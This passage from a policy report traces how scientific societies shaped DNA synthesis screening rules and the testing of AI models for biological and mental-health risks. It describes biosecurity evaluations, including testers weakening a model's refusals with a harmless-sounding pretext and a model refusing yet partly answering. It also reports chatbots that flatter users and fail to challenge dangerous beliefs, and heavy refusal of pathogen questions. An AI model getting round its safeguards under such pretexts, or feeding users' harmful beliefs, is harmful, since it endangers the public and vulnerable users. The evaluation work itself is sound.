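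The two firms that had tried to remove the expert eventually promised to employ one, and gained control of the rules in return. Tucker found the two codes "remarkably similar" in substance. The IASB had drafted its code openly with any firm that wanted to take part, whereas the IGSC's founders wrote theirs in secret and gave only members a say in later changes. Smaller suppliers worried that the consortium would ignore them.

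### A draft rule and a meeting of scientists

Eight days after the IGSC's announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance for suppliers. It covered only orders of at least 200 letters of double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell whole genes. It recommended a method called Best Match, which flags an order only if the closest known match to its sequence comes from a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists.

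Suppose, to use invented figures, that an order is 97 per cent identical to a gene from a harmless bacterium and 96 per cent identical to the same gene in the anthrax bacterium. Best Match lets the order through because the harmless bacterium is the closer match. A reviewer who reads all the close matches, as the IGSC's members required, sees the anthrax bacterium in second place and can ask the customer about it. Best Match also passes a perfect copy of a dangerous gene if the organism is not on the lists. Officials left the SARS virus off the main list because they did not want to impede public health research on it.

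On 11 January 2010, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a meeting about the draft. The AAAS takes members from every science, so it is not a professional society for one field, but its meeting was the clearest contribution by any scientific membership body to the test's content. The participants, from universities, nonprofits and companies, criticised the 200-letter threshold as arbitrary and Best Match as too weak. A summary of their views went to the government as a formal comment.

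In its reply to comments, published in the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), the government agreed that the threshold had no scientific justification. The final guidance recommended screening all double-stranded orders, though suppliers still had to look only for dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more. The government rejected the criticism of Best Match and kept the method, saying that nobody had clear criteria for deciding what else to flag. A National Academies study had just concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous.

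The AAAS cannot take all the credit for the threshold. The government also received 22 individual responses, several of which made the same point, and it noted that most suppliers already screened every order of this kind. Officials agreed to change the policy where most suppliers would have nothing new to do, but not where the change would have required more expert judgement.

It was also unclear whether anyone had tried the official method. Jean Peccoud, a synthetic biologist, doubted that anyone had, and he had undergraduates build the screen for a student competition. According to Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, they reported in 2011 that the draft's definite criteria were a strength and its reliance on a single match was a limitation.

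Apart from the AAAS meeting, societies mainly provided places to publish. For instance, the 2017 article by DiEuliis and colleagues appeared in mSphere, a journal of the American Society for Microbiology, though publication there does not make it the society's position. Tucker had suggested that large scientific societies could refuse to buy DNA from firms that did not screen orders, but societies have little use for DNA, and his example of a customer already applying such pressure was the drug company AstraZeneca.

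### Whether the norm needed a trade association

The 2010 guidance was voluntary, yet a review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found in 2015 that compliance was pervasive. The largest firms would probably have screened even without the IGSC. Blue Heron was screening years before the consortium existed, the IASB had a code before the IGSC did, and the automated plan had collapsed two months before the IGSC's announcement. Big customers also wanted screening, and a supplier whose DNA turned up in a weapon could expect a lawsuit.

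With only the government's guidance to follow, firms might well have screened less carefully. One participant in the AAAS meeting warned that once the government endorsed Best Match, firms that favoured cheap methods would adopt it and the others would have to follow to stay competitive. The IGSC's members had promised one another to do more than Best Match required, and in 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues found their procedures stricter than the guidance. The consortium also built a shared database of regulated pathogens, which saved each member from compiling its own. BGI, a large Chinese supplier, joined although China had no national guidance on screening. A California law of 2022 directs public universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when they write rules for buying synthetic genes.

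This evidence suggests that the norm would have spread among large suppliers without the IGSC, but in a weaker and less uniform form. Nobody can check this against a similar industry that had no association. The 2006 consortium had also shown that an industry group might not last.

The IGSC had no power over firms that did not join. In 2017 its 11 members held about 80 per cent of the market, roughly the same share as its five founders had held. Market share overstates the protection, because a person with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out a more demanding goal for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. By 2030, more than 80 per cent of all companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines to make it should screen both orders and customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening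 at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, but smaller ones remained inconsistent.

The economics had also turned against companies that screened voluntarily. In 2010 Tucker argued that screening was so cheap that a supplier could gain no price advantage by skipping it. DNA then became much cheaper, without a similar fall in the cost of expert reviewers. By 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues were warning that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. They attributed most of the cost of sequence screening to ambiguous orders that a trained person had to judge. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), Gammack, the head of a DNA company, complained that suppliers who skip screening may win the order.

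This largely explains why an industry asked for regulation. Mehta and Hopkins raise a more self-interested possibility, that large suppliers would gain from a mandate because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

### From advice to a condition of funding

In October 2023 the health department replaced its guidance with a new version, which was still voluntary. It added RNA and single-stranded DNA, lowered the minimum length for screening to 50 letters, and extended screening to harmful sequences from organisms not on any official list.

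Concern about AI led to the first requirement. In his executive order on AI, also of October 2023, President Biden told the White House science office (OSTP) to set up a screening framework and funding agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that April and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. From April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The advisory board had asked for such a purchasing rule in 2006.

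The federal government can influence screening widely through its grants. According to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. Sarah Carter, a policy consultant whom Gerhard interviewed, no longer considered screening voluntary in the United States because nearly every life sciences institution has some federal funding.

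The weak point was that suppliers only had to declare that they complied, without proving it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop stress tests, but neither had delivered when President Trump cancelled the AI order in January 2025.

Trump kept the idea of screening, but on 5 May 2025 he ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that this includes a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) was among those who commented, and it supported comprehensive and verifiable screening.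 EBRC is neither a professional society nor a trade association, since it brings together researchers from universities, companies and government. It cautions that its publications do not necessarily reflect every member's views.

### The open letter of June 2026

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require every gene supplier to screen its orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes. The signatories of an open letter released on 3 June urged Congress to require screening that session by sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of the machines that produce it. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening.

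News reports the next day focused on three rivals: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Semafor reported that they had "jointly called for laws to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons". That joint call was the open letter. Their names head the list of signatories in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and Semafor's quotation that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" comes from the letter.

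The letter the chief executives signed asked for new duties on DNA suppliers and equipment makers but none on AI developers, a narrower request than Semafor's description suggests. Anthropic separately proposed rules for developers that month. The letter's signatories called the evidence on present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and argued that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

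Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, according to GEN (2026), a biotechnology magazine that printed it. The DNA industry was well represented, and one signatory, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, chaired the IGSC's board. Dozens of biologists also signed, listed with their universities or companies, but none signed as an officer of a professional scientific society.

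### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the certification requirements. A supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

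NIST will set the standards for screening, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm that identifies them, and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The IASB had considered sending such fake orders in 2009. NIST, a government institute, has thus taken over the technical decisions that the IGSC's founders had refused to hand to outside experts. The penalties are severe by the standards of research policy. An offender can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

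The Guardian's 78-letter sequence would now be long enough for a certified supplier to check. But a newspaper has no federal grant, so it could still order from an uncertified supplier, as could privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by merging two pending bills into one that covers every supplier selling to American customers. A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, which a later president can revise.

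Biologists welcomed the policy with reservations, several of which appear in 王's (2026) *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the magazine Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a terrorist could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about benchtop machines already in use, which the policy does not cover, and about ways to alter a pathogen without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. The screening software also needs continual work because AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

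AI was one of the stated reasons for the policy, but the duties fall on sellers and buyers of DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) concluded that they do "not necessarily" fall on developers of biological design tools or of the AI models behind them. The policy therefore does not clearly require a company to test a model that can help design a virus, and tests of AI models for biological risk have developed separately.

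## Microbiologists and the testing of AI models for biological risk

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) is the professional society best placed to judge whether an AI model could help someone misuse a pathogen. It had more than 38,000 members in January 2026 and has long advised the US government on dangerous research. But the tests that AI developers use for biological risk came from a nonprofit, university researchers, contractors and the developers' own trade association.

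### Advice about laboratories

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) influences risky research most directly as a publisher. In 2003 its editors joined those of Science, Nature and other journals in a statement on security, which said that if the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the benefit to society, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it. This affects anyone who wants to publish in those journals, whether or not they belong to a society. Twenty years later ASM told the White House science office that its 15 journals had a rigorous process for such papers, and offered that process as a model for other publishers.

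ASM was replying to questions about federal oversight of dual-use research of concern, whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and of research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. ASM supported a single set of rules for both, but said that much less than 1 per cent of pathogen projects needed extra oversight. It wanted officials to choose those projects by the risk of the experiment, because lists of dangerous organisms go out of date and encourage "box-checking". It also wanted to keep exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

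The government has since become stricter. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy to stop what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions were broad and the penalties high. It found the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research unclear, and it expected the ban to weaken the country's preparation for epidemics.

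The policy hardly affects AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not ban purely computational research, including the development of models that can design new agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. The policy may therefore require a virologist to give up an experiment but allow a colleague to build software that could design the same organism.

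### Judging the rules for their own work

One reason to discount ASM's advice on these policies is that they bind its own members. Microbiologists lose time and grants when oversight expands, while the public bears most of the risk if a virus escapes. The figure of less than 1 per cent comes from ASM, whose members would have to go through the extra reviews. ASM also wrote in 2023 that no one wants to pursue a project that poses unnecessary risk. That is probably true of nearly all scientists, but someone eager to do an experiment can sincerely underestimate its danger.

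The reply is that only people who do the work can tell which restrictions are useless. ASM gave the example of vaccine developers, who often have to make a new virus more virulent in mice first, which doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous to people. An official who has never worked with animal models could easily write a rule that treats this step as alarming. ASM also warned that extending the rules to "moderately virulent" pathogens could cut off work on common colds and herpesviruses.

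One way to test the reply is to see whether specialists who want stricter safeguards agree with ASM. They agree about lists of organisms but not about how strict the rules should be. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also found such lists inflexible and likely to give a false sense of security. But in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu said that biosafety oversight had paid too little attention to risks to society as a whole, and she wanted binding requirements for research on potential pandemic pathogens. ASM's advice on what a rule would catch therefore deserves more trust than its advice on how much risk the public should accept.

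Rules for testing AI models would not put microbiologists in the same position, because the developers would do the work. Microbiologists would have a smaller and different stake, because a chatbot that refuses every question about viruses is of little use to a virologist.

### What ASM has said about AI

In 2023 the White House asked whether some computer-only research needed a risk review. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) answered that building a pathogen from a sequence alone was very difficult and that there was no evidence of a real threat at the time. It recommended considering a National Academies review to gather evidence before anyone made new policy.

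By July 2025 the Academies had published a report on AI and biosecurity that the Department of Defense had commissioned. ASM (2025) cited it in a letter on the AI strategy of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most of the letter was about microbiologists' use of AI, for example to look for antibiotics, and their need for better data. On biosecurity, ASM repeated the report's conclusion that current risks were low and its recommendation of an "if-then" approach, in which agreed safeguards take effect if a model gains a certain ability. ASM suggested that research funders develop policies to restrict sensitive biological data to trusted users and to stop AI products from answering dangerous prompts.

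ASM did not ask developers to test their models, whether in that letter, its 2023 comments or its July 2026 statement. Its suggestions would be hard to carry out without tests, because someone has to find out whether a model has gained the ability or still answers the prompts. NIH was also unlikely to impose the suggestions, since it funds researchers and has no general authority over AI companies. ASM was at about the same stage as the imaginary mycologists when they had agreed on their sentence about mushrooms but had not yet collected any photographs.

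ASM had further opportunities in 2026, when NIH was revising its biosafety policy. ASM requested a meeting for its biosafety experts, which was held in February, and in June it invited NIH officials to its annual conference (NIH, 2026). NIH's summary lists better coordination to reduce burdens, closing gaps between agencies, and matching oversight to risk as the three points members raised there, and does not list AI. Six months earlier, Pannu had asked Congress to make sure the revision covered organisms designed with AI, because existing guidelines assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change.

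Members of ABSA International, the professional society for biosafety specialists, assess laboratory hazards and train people to work safely, so they know more about accidents than about what a chatbot could teach an attacker. They would be useful in tests that put people in a real laboratory. The largest public test of that kind had a biosafety committee, but its organisers do not mention ABSA among the many groups they thank.

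### Choosing which abilities to test

University biosecurity centres took up the question that ASM left to others. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent the US government at least six sets of comments on AI between September 2024 and October 2025. Some went to NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, which were working on how to test models.

Pannu and colleagues proposed a way to choose what to test. They took the categories of dangerous research that biologists and officials had already identified and looked for an AI ability that corresponded to each. For instance, research on helping a virus evade immunity corresponds to a model's ability to design variants that do so. Of the examples they gave, this was the only one that scientists had fully achieved and validated. They would first test for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because the damage from an agent that doesn't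 spread between people is limited.

Their main concern was biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and are mostly tools for experts. Developers had mostly tested chatbots. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Pannu told Congress that there was still no comprehensive shared understanding of which abilities mattered. She wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government institute that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, to have the authority to define them.

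Microbiologists influenced this proposal, since it relies on decades of argument about dangerous experiments. Those arguments reached AI through National Academies reports, a federal advisory board and government policy. The clearest demand for compulsory testing came from Tom Inglesby, a co-author of the paper and director of the Johns Hopkins centre. He told Chow, in the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that developers should have to evaluate every new language model for pandemic-level risks before releasing it.

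### The virology benchmark

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and university researchers and published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many with images. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker must identify the most likely cause. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse but left out openly hazardous material. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the questions, and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search.

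Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on the test. The experts' score looks low partly because SecureBio gives credit for a multiple-response question only when the respondent selects all the correct answers. If a virologist judges each of five statements correctly three times out of four, and her errors are independent, she will get the whole question right only 24 per cent of the time.

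Comparing a model with one expert at a time may also overstate the model's relative ability, because a virologist with a failed experiment can ask colleagues for help. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts does on the test. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended the grant. Its *SecureBio — General Support* describes another grant of $4 million over three years. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, supported the benchmark itself through the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

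Many American virologists belong to ASM, so its members may well have written some of the questions, but they would have done so as individuals. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Chow mentions a professional society in describing how the test was developed.

Models have since improved. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it. The model scored 52.0 per cent on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning it. They found that the model usually refused to give dangerous practical detail, but a harmless-sounding reason for asking could sometimes weaken its refusals.

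Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. On SecureBio's related test about especially worrying human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but did very well on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate what the model knows, but leaving them out, as SecureBio does in some comparisons, bases the score on a small and possibly unusual set of questions. To find out how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, a developer needs to test a version that doesn't refuse.

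Scores from different versions of the test are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the full benchmark as 279 questions instead of 322 and uses only the 107 that need no images. It warns that the result does not represent performance on the whole test.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio licenses tests to several developers, assesses models before release and recruits experts to provide scores for comparison. It also has a contract with CAISI and is part of another with the European Union's AI Office. Another of its benchmarks has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. SecureBio's choice of which prompts a model should refuse matters to microbiologists because it could determine which of their questions a model will answer.

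Nemesys Insights, another contractor supported by the AI Safety Fund, produced about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. It organised them by the steps an attacker would have to complete, so that a developer can see where a model helps most.

### A trial with 153 novices

A benchmark shows what a model can tell an expert who asks a precise question, but the more worrying case is a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience as they worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

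The organisers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid participants by the hour. Most were undergraduates. The organisers randomly gave 77 participants access to ordinary websites and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the websites. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

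The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI models | Websites only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without, so the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that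 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their VCT scores, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill that is easier to learn by watching. Another is that the models gave incorrect advice, which a novice would struggle to notice. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, summarised in the Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave such advice.

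Psychologists judge validity separately for each use of a test score, and by that standard the trial weakens one use of the VCT. A high score is good evidence that a model can help with an expert's problem, but poor evidence that it will enable a beginner to complete the whole job. The models in the trial are now more than a year old and much weaker than the best current ones, so the results don't show that today's models are safe. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with each new model would be difficult because it takes eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

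The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the trial. An advisory board of ten people with backgrounds in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and had to authorise publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. They thank staff at six AI developers for helping to design and run the study, along with SecureBio, RAND and Johns Hopkins University, but they do not thank any professional society.

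### Tests for models that use biological software

The trial measured what people do with a chatbot's advice. Developers now also have to consider AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves and operate specialised biological software that used to require training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) recommends testing an agent and its software together, because the combination may be able to do things that neither can do alone. Evaluators should check whether the agent can complete multi-step work, and whether it can use published papers to rebuild a tool that its makers had restricted.

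SecureBio already runs tests of this kind, but GPT-5.5 refused so many of the protein-design tasks in one of them that it was hard to draw conclusions. Sometimes the model refused and then supplied part of the answer anyway, so counting only refusals would have overstated its safety. To decide what such tests should cover, the Forum consulted outside specialists in AI safety and biosecurity as well as experts employed by its member companies, whose models the next tests will evaluate.

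## Psychologists and suicide-prevention specialists on chatbots

In testimony to Congress in September 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) asked AI developers to test their models, which the microbiologists' main society has not done in its comments on AI. The APA had earlier complained to a regulator about chatbots that posed as therapists. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), a smaller body, instead began advising one developer, Anthropic, on how its Claude models should talk with people who are thinking of suicide.

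### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

APA's complaint followed two lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had an intense relationship with the company's chatbots and died by suicide. Families in Texas sued that December. Futurism reported that the second suit drew attention to the site's many "therapists" and "psychologists", which the families said broke licensing laws. Users create these characters, so nobody has checked the "psychologists" for knowledge of psychology.

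APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, cited the Florida case when he asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. Harris (2025) dates his letter to December 2024. A footnote in APA's later testimony gives the date as 15 July 2024, but that must be a mistake, since Garcia had not yet sued.

APA also gave the FTC a presentation, which newspapers reported on in February 2025. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*, Evans objected that the chatbots did not challenge users' beliefs even when those beliefs became dangerous, which he called "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do". In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), he said APA had acted partly because chatbots had become so realistic. He thought that ten years earlier, a user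 would have known that no person was answering.

A bereaved mother and her lawyers put this risk on the public record, and the society then lent its professional authority to an accusation already before the courts. Anyone could check part of the accusation by asking a chatbot whether it has a licence, but finding out whether a month of its flattery leaves a lonely person worse off requires a proper test.

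### What the association wants tested

Vaile Wright, senior director of health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, testified before a House subcommittee on 3 September 2025. Her written testimony for the association, which has more than 173,000 members and affiliates, described a Character.AI chatbot that had taken part in over 4.9 million chats while presenting itself as a psychologist. The testimony urged Congress to require "rigorous, independent testing for harms across diverse populations" before developers deploy a model widely. It also called for independent checks of chatbots' health claims and safety procedures, especially where young people use them.

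Wright offered digital therapeutics as a precedent. These programs treat conditions such as insomnia under a clinician's supervision. The Food and Drug Administration regulates them as medical devices, and patients need a prescription or an order from a licensed provider to get them.

Prinstein (2025), APA's chief of psychology, made the case to the Senate two weeks later. His testimony focused on adolescents, because he feared chatbots would erode their social skills. An appendix gave policy recommendations for each of the harms he had identified.

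The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), published that November, contains the fullest list of demands. Three APA staff members, including Wright, led the work, advised by a panel of 15 specialists. Most of the panelists worked at universities, and four listed a position at a company, including a senior vice-president of mpathic and the founder of Wayde AI.

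Some demands concern design. Developers should keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take breaks, and limit the chatbot's memory so that it seems less like an old friend. Other demands concern testing. An independent auditor should check the safety, efficacy, bias and data security of every AI model intended for wellness or mental health support before its release, and people should keep auditing a representative sample of conversations afterward. Developers should also rigorously test how their products pass a user in crisis to human help.

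APA's call for audits covers only products "intended" for mental health, which excludes the largest products. ChatGPT's developer could truthfully say that it is a general-purpose chatbot, not a mental health product, and needs no audit. APA knew about this problem, because elsewhere in the advisory it complained that people use such chatbots for support whatever their makers intended. It partly addressed the problem by separately asking lawmakers to require independent testing before release of any AI system that children and adolescents can access. That would cover most popular chatbots, but only for harms to young people.

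According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), specialists at a January 2026 workshop for the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted governments, health systems and industry to address all generative AI, including products not designed for mental health.

APA co-wrote the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, so it knows what a good test needs, but its advisory contains no questions, scoring rule or pass mark for the test it requests. APA asks researchers to develop standard methods independently of industry-led studies. By the logic of the *Standards*, each item on the auditor's list would need its own evidence, because an app that never encourages self-harm may still do nothing for depression.

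Psychologists also have a stake in the outcome, since chatbots offer a cheaper imitation of a service that many APA members sell. A scandal over military interrogations had already raised doubts about the association's independence. The association wants developers to involve psychologists "throughout the entire development process". But the advisory also acknowledges that purpose-built apps may reduce loneliness or help people stop smoking, and that many people turn to chatbots because they can't find or afford a therapist.

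### What changed, and who can claim it

The FTC announced an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, about nine months after Evans's letter. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the inquiry covers how companies profit from users' engagement, handle their data and limit risks such as psychological manipulation. It is a study that may or may not lead to enforcement. California's two senators, Schiff and Padilla (2025), welcomed it and urged the FTC to consider the full range of harms, particularly to children.

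Others besides APA had asked for an investigation. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) made a similar complaint to the FTC and every state's attorney general and licensing boards. At least 11 other organisations joined the complaint, while APA only received a copy. In August the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. APA had written to the FTC before both events, so it deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

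Character.AI, which had many young users, announced in October 2025 that it would restrict access for those under 18. In the National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025), the union's president pointed to parents who had been "shouting from the rooftops". She and a group of senators had called for legislation that same week, and the company was still fighting lawsuits. APA's advisory came out too late to affect the decision, but its letter and testimony may have contributed.

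OpenAI came closer to making psychologists' concerns part of routine testing. In October 2025 it announced that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It also added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for its future models. Emotional dependence is one of APA's main worries, so APA may have influenced this choice. But OpenAI had recruited the clinicians individually through its own network.

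In 2022, Anthropic began testing Claude for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This was about two years before Evans complained to the FTC about chatbots that never challenge users.

State legislators have acted mostly on disclosure and crisis response. A California law of October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and another bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Illinois had already banned AI from providing therapy. JCOTS (2026), the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, reviewed other states' chatbot laws and two Virginia bills.

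The ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals matches APA's request, although the consumer groups had also complained about the practice. APA also asked for independent testing before release, but the California and Illinois laws don't require it, and Congress has not enacted such a requirement.

### A coalition outside the old societies

APA continued to argue its case in 2026. In June, for example, Wright joined a public discussion of whether regulation can keep pace with AI in mental health care, held as part of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences project. Some of the psychologists who want chatbots tested were organising outside APA.

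In February 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) announced the launch of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, founded by Zak Stein. Its supporters included Prinstein and his university, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, as well as the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology industry. By October the coalition had dropped "Harms" from its name. It is not a professional society, because campaigning organisations helped set it up. SmarterArticles quotes a description of the coalition's literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

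The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes those present as psychologists and civil society leaders, and *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) also mentions lawyers and parents. APA sent representatives. The participants agreed on seven subjects that urgently need research, including suicidal crises, dependency and child development. Policy, legal and public health organisations also promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

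That promise doesn't bind any developer, and a framework would still have to be turned into a test. The coalition is also inviting adults whose behaviour, mood or relationships changed after long use of a chatbot to describe what happened. Their accounts can help researchers decide which harms to test for, but they can't show how common those harms are, because people who had no trouble have little reason to write in.

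Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă privind sfaturile despre sănătatea mintală oferite de inteligența artificială* reports on a British Psychological Society survey of 197 practitioners. About 88 per cent worried that clients relied too much on AI, and about 76 per cent thought it was harming clients' wellbeing. This survey has a similar limitation, because therapists mostly meet people who need more help than a chatbot gave them and so hear little from satisfied users.

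The European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a society for researchers on the brain and its treatment, has formed a group of 19 experts to write a framework for assessing the risks and benefits of AI in mental health, according to UA.News' *Europa tworzy grupę ds. AI w zdrowiu psychicznym*. The group has drafted a three-year plan. Developers release new models every few months, so the framework will be useful only if it doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves.

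### Advice from inside the tent

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) includes researchers, clinicians, helpline workers and people who have experienced suicidal crises, so it is broader than a society for one profession. In late 2025 Anthropic announced that IASP was convening experts to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic planned to use the guidance to train the model, design the product and evaluate both.

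IASP can talk to the people who decide what Claude should do, which is access few societies have. APA, for example, has to persuade a regulator or legislature to put pressure on a company. But outsiders can see very little of the exchange between IASP and Anthropic. Although Anthropic promised to be open about its own methods and results, its announcement doesn't name IASP's experts, disclose whether Anthropic pays for their help, or commit anyone to publishing the guidance.

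IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* describes an event that IASP co-hosted at the 2026 World Health Assembly in Geneva. It calls IASP's work on suicide prevention and AI "developing" and does not mention Anthropic. Neither IASP's account nor Anthropic's links a particular change in Claude, or in the tests, to IASP's advice.

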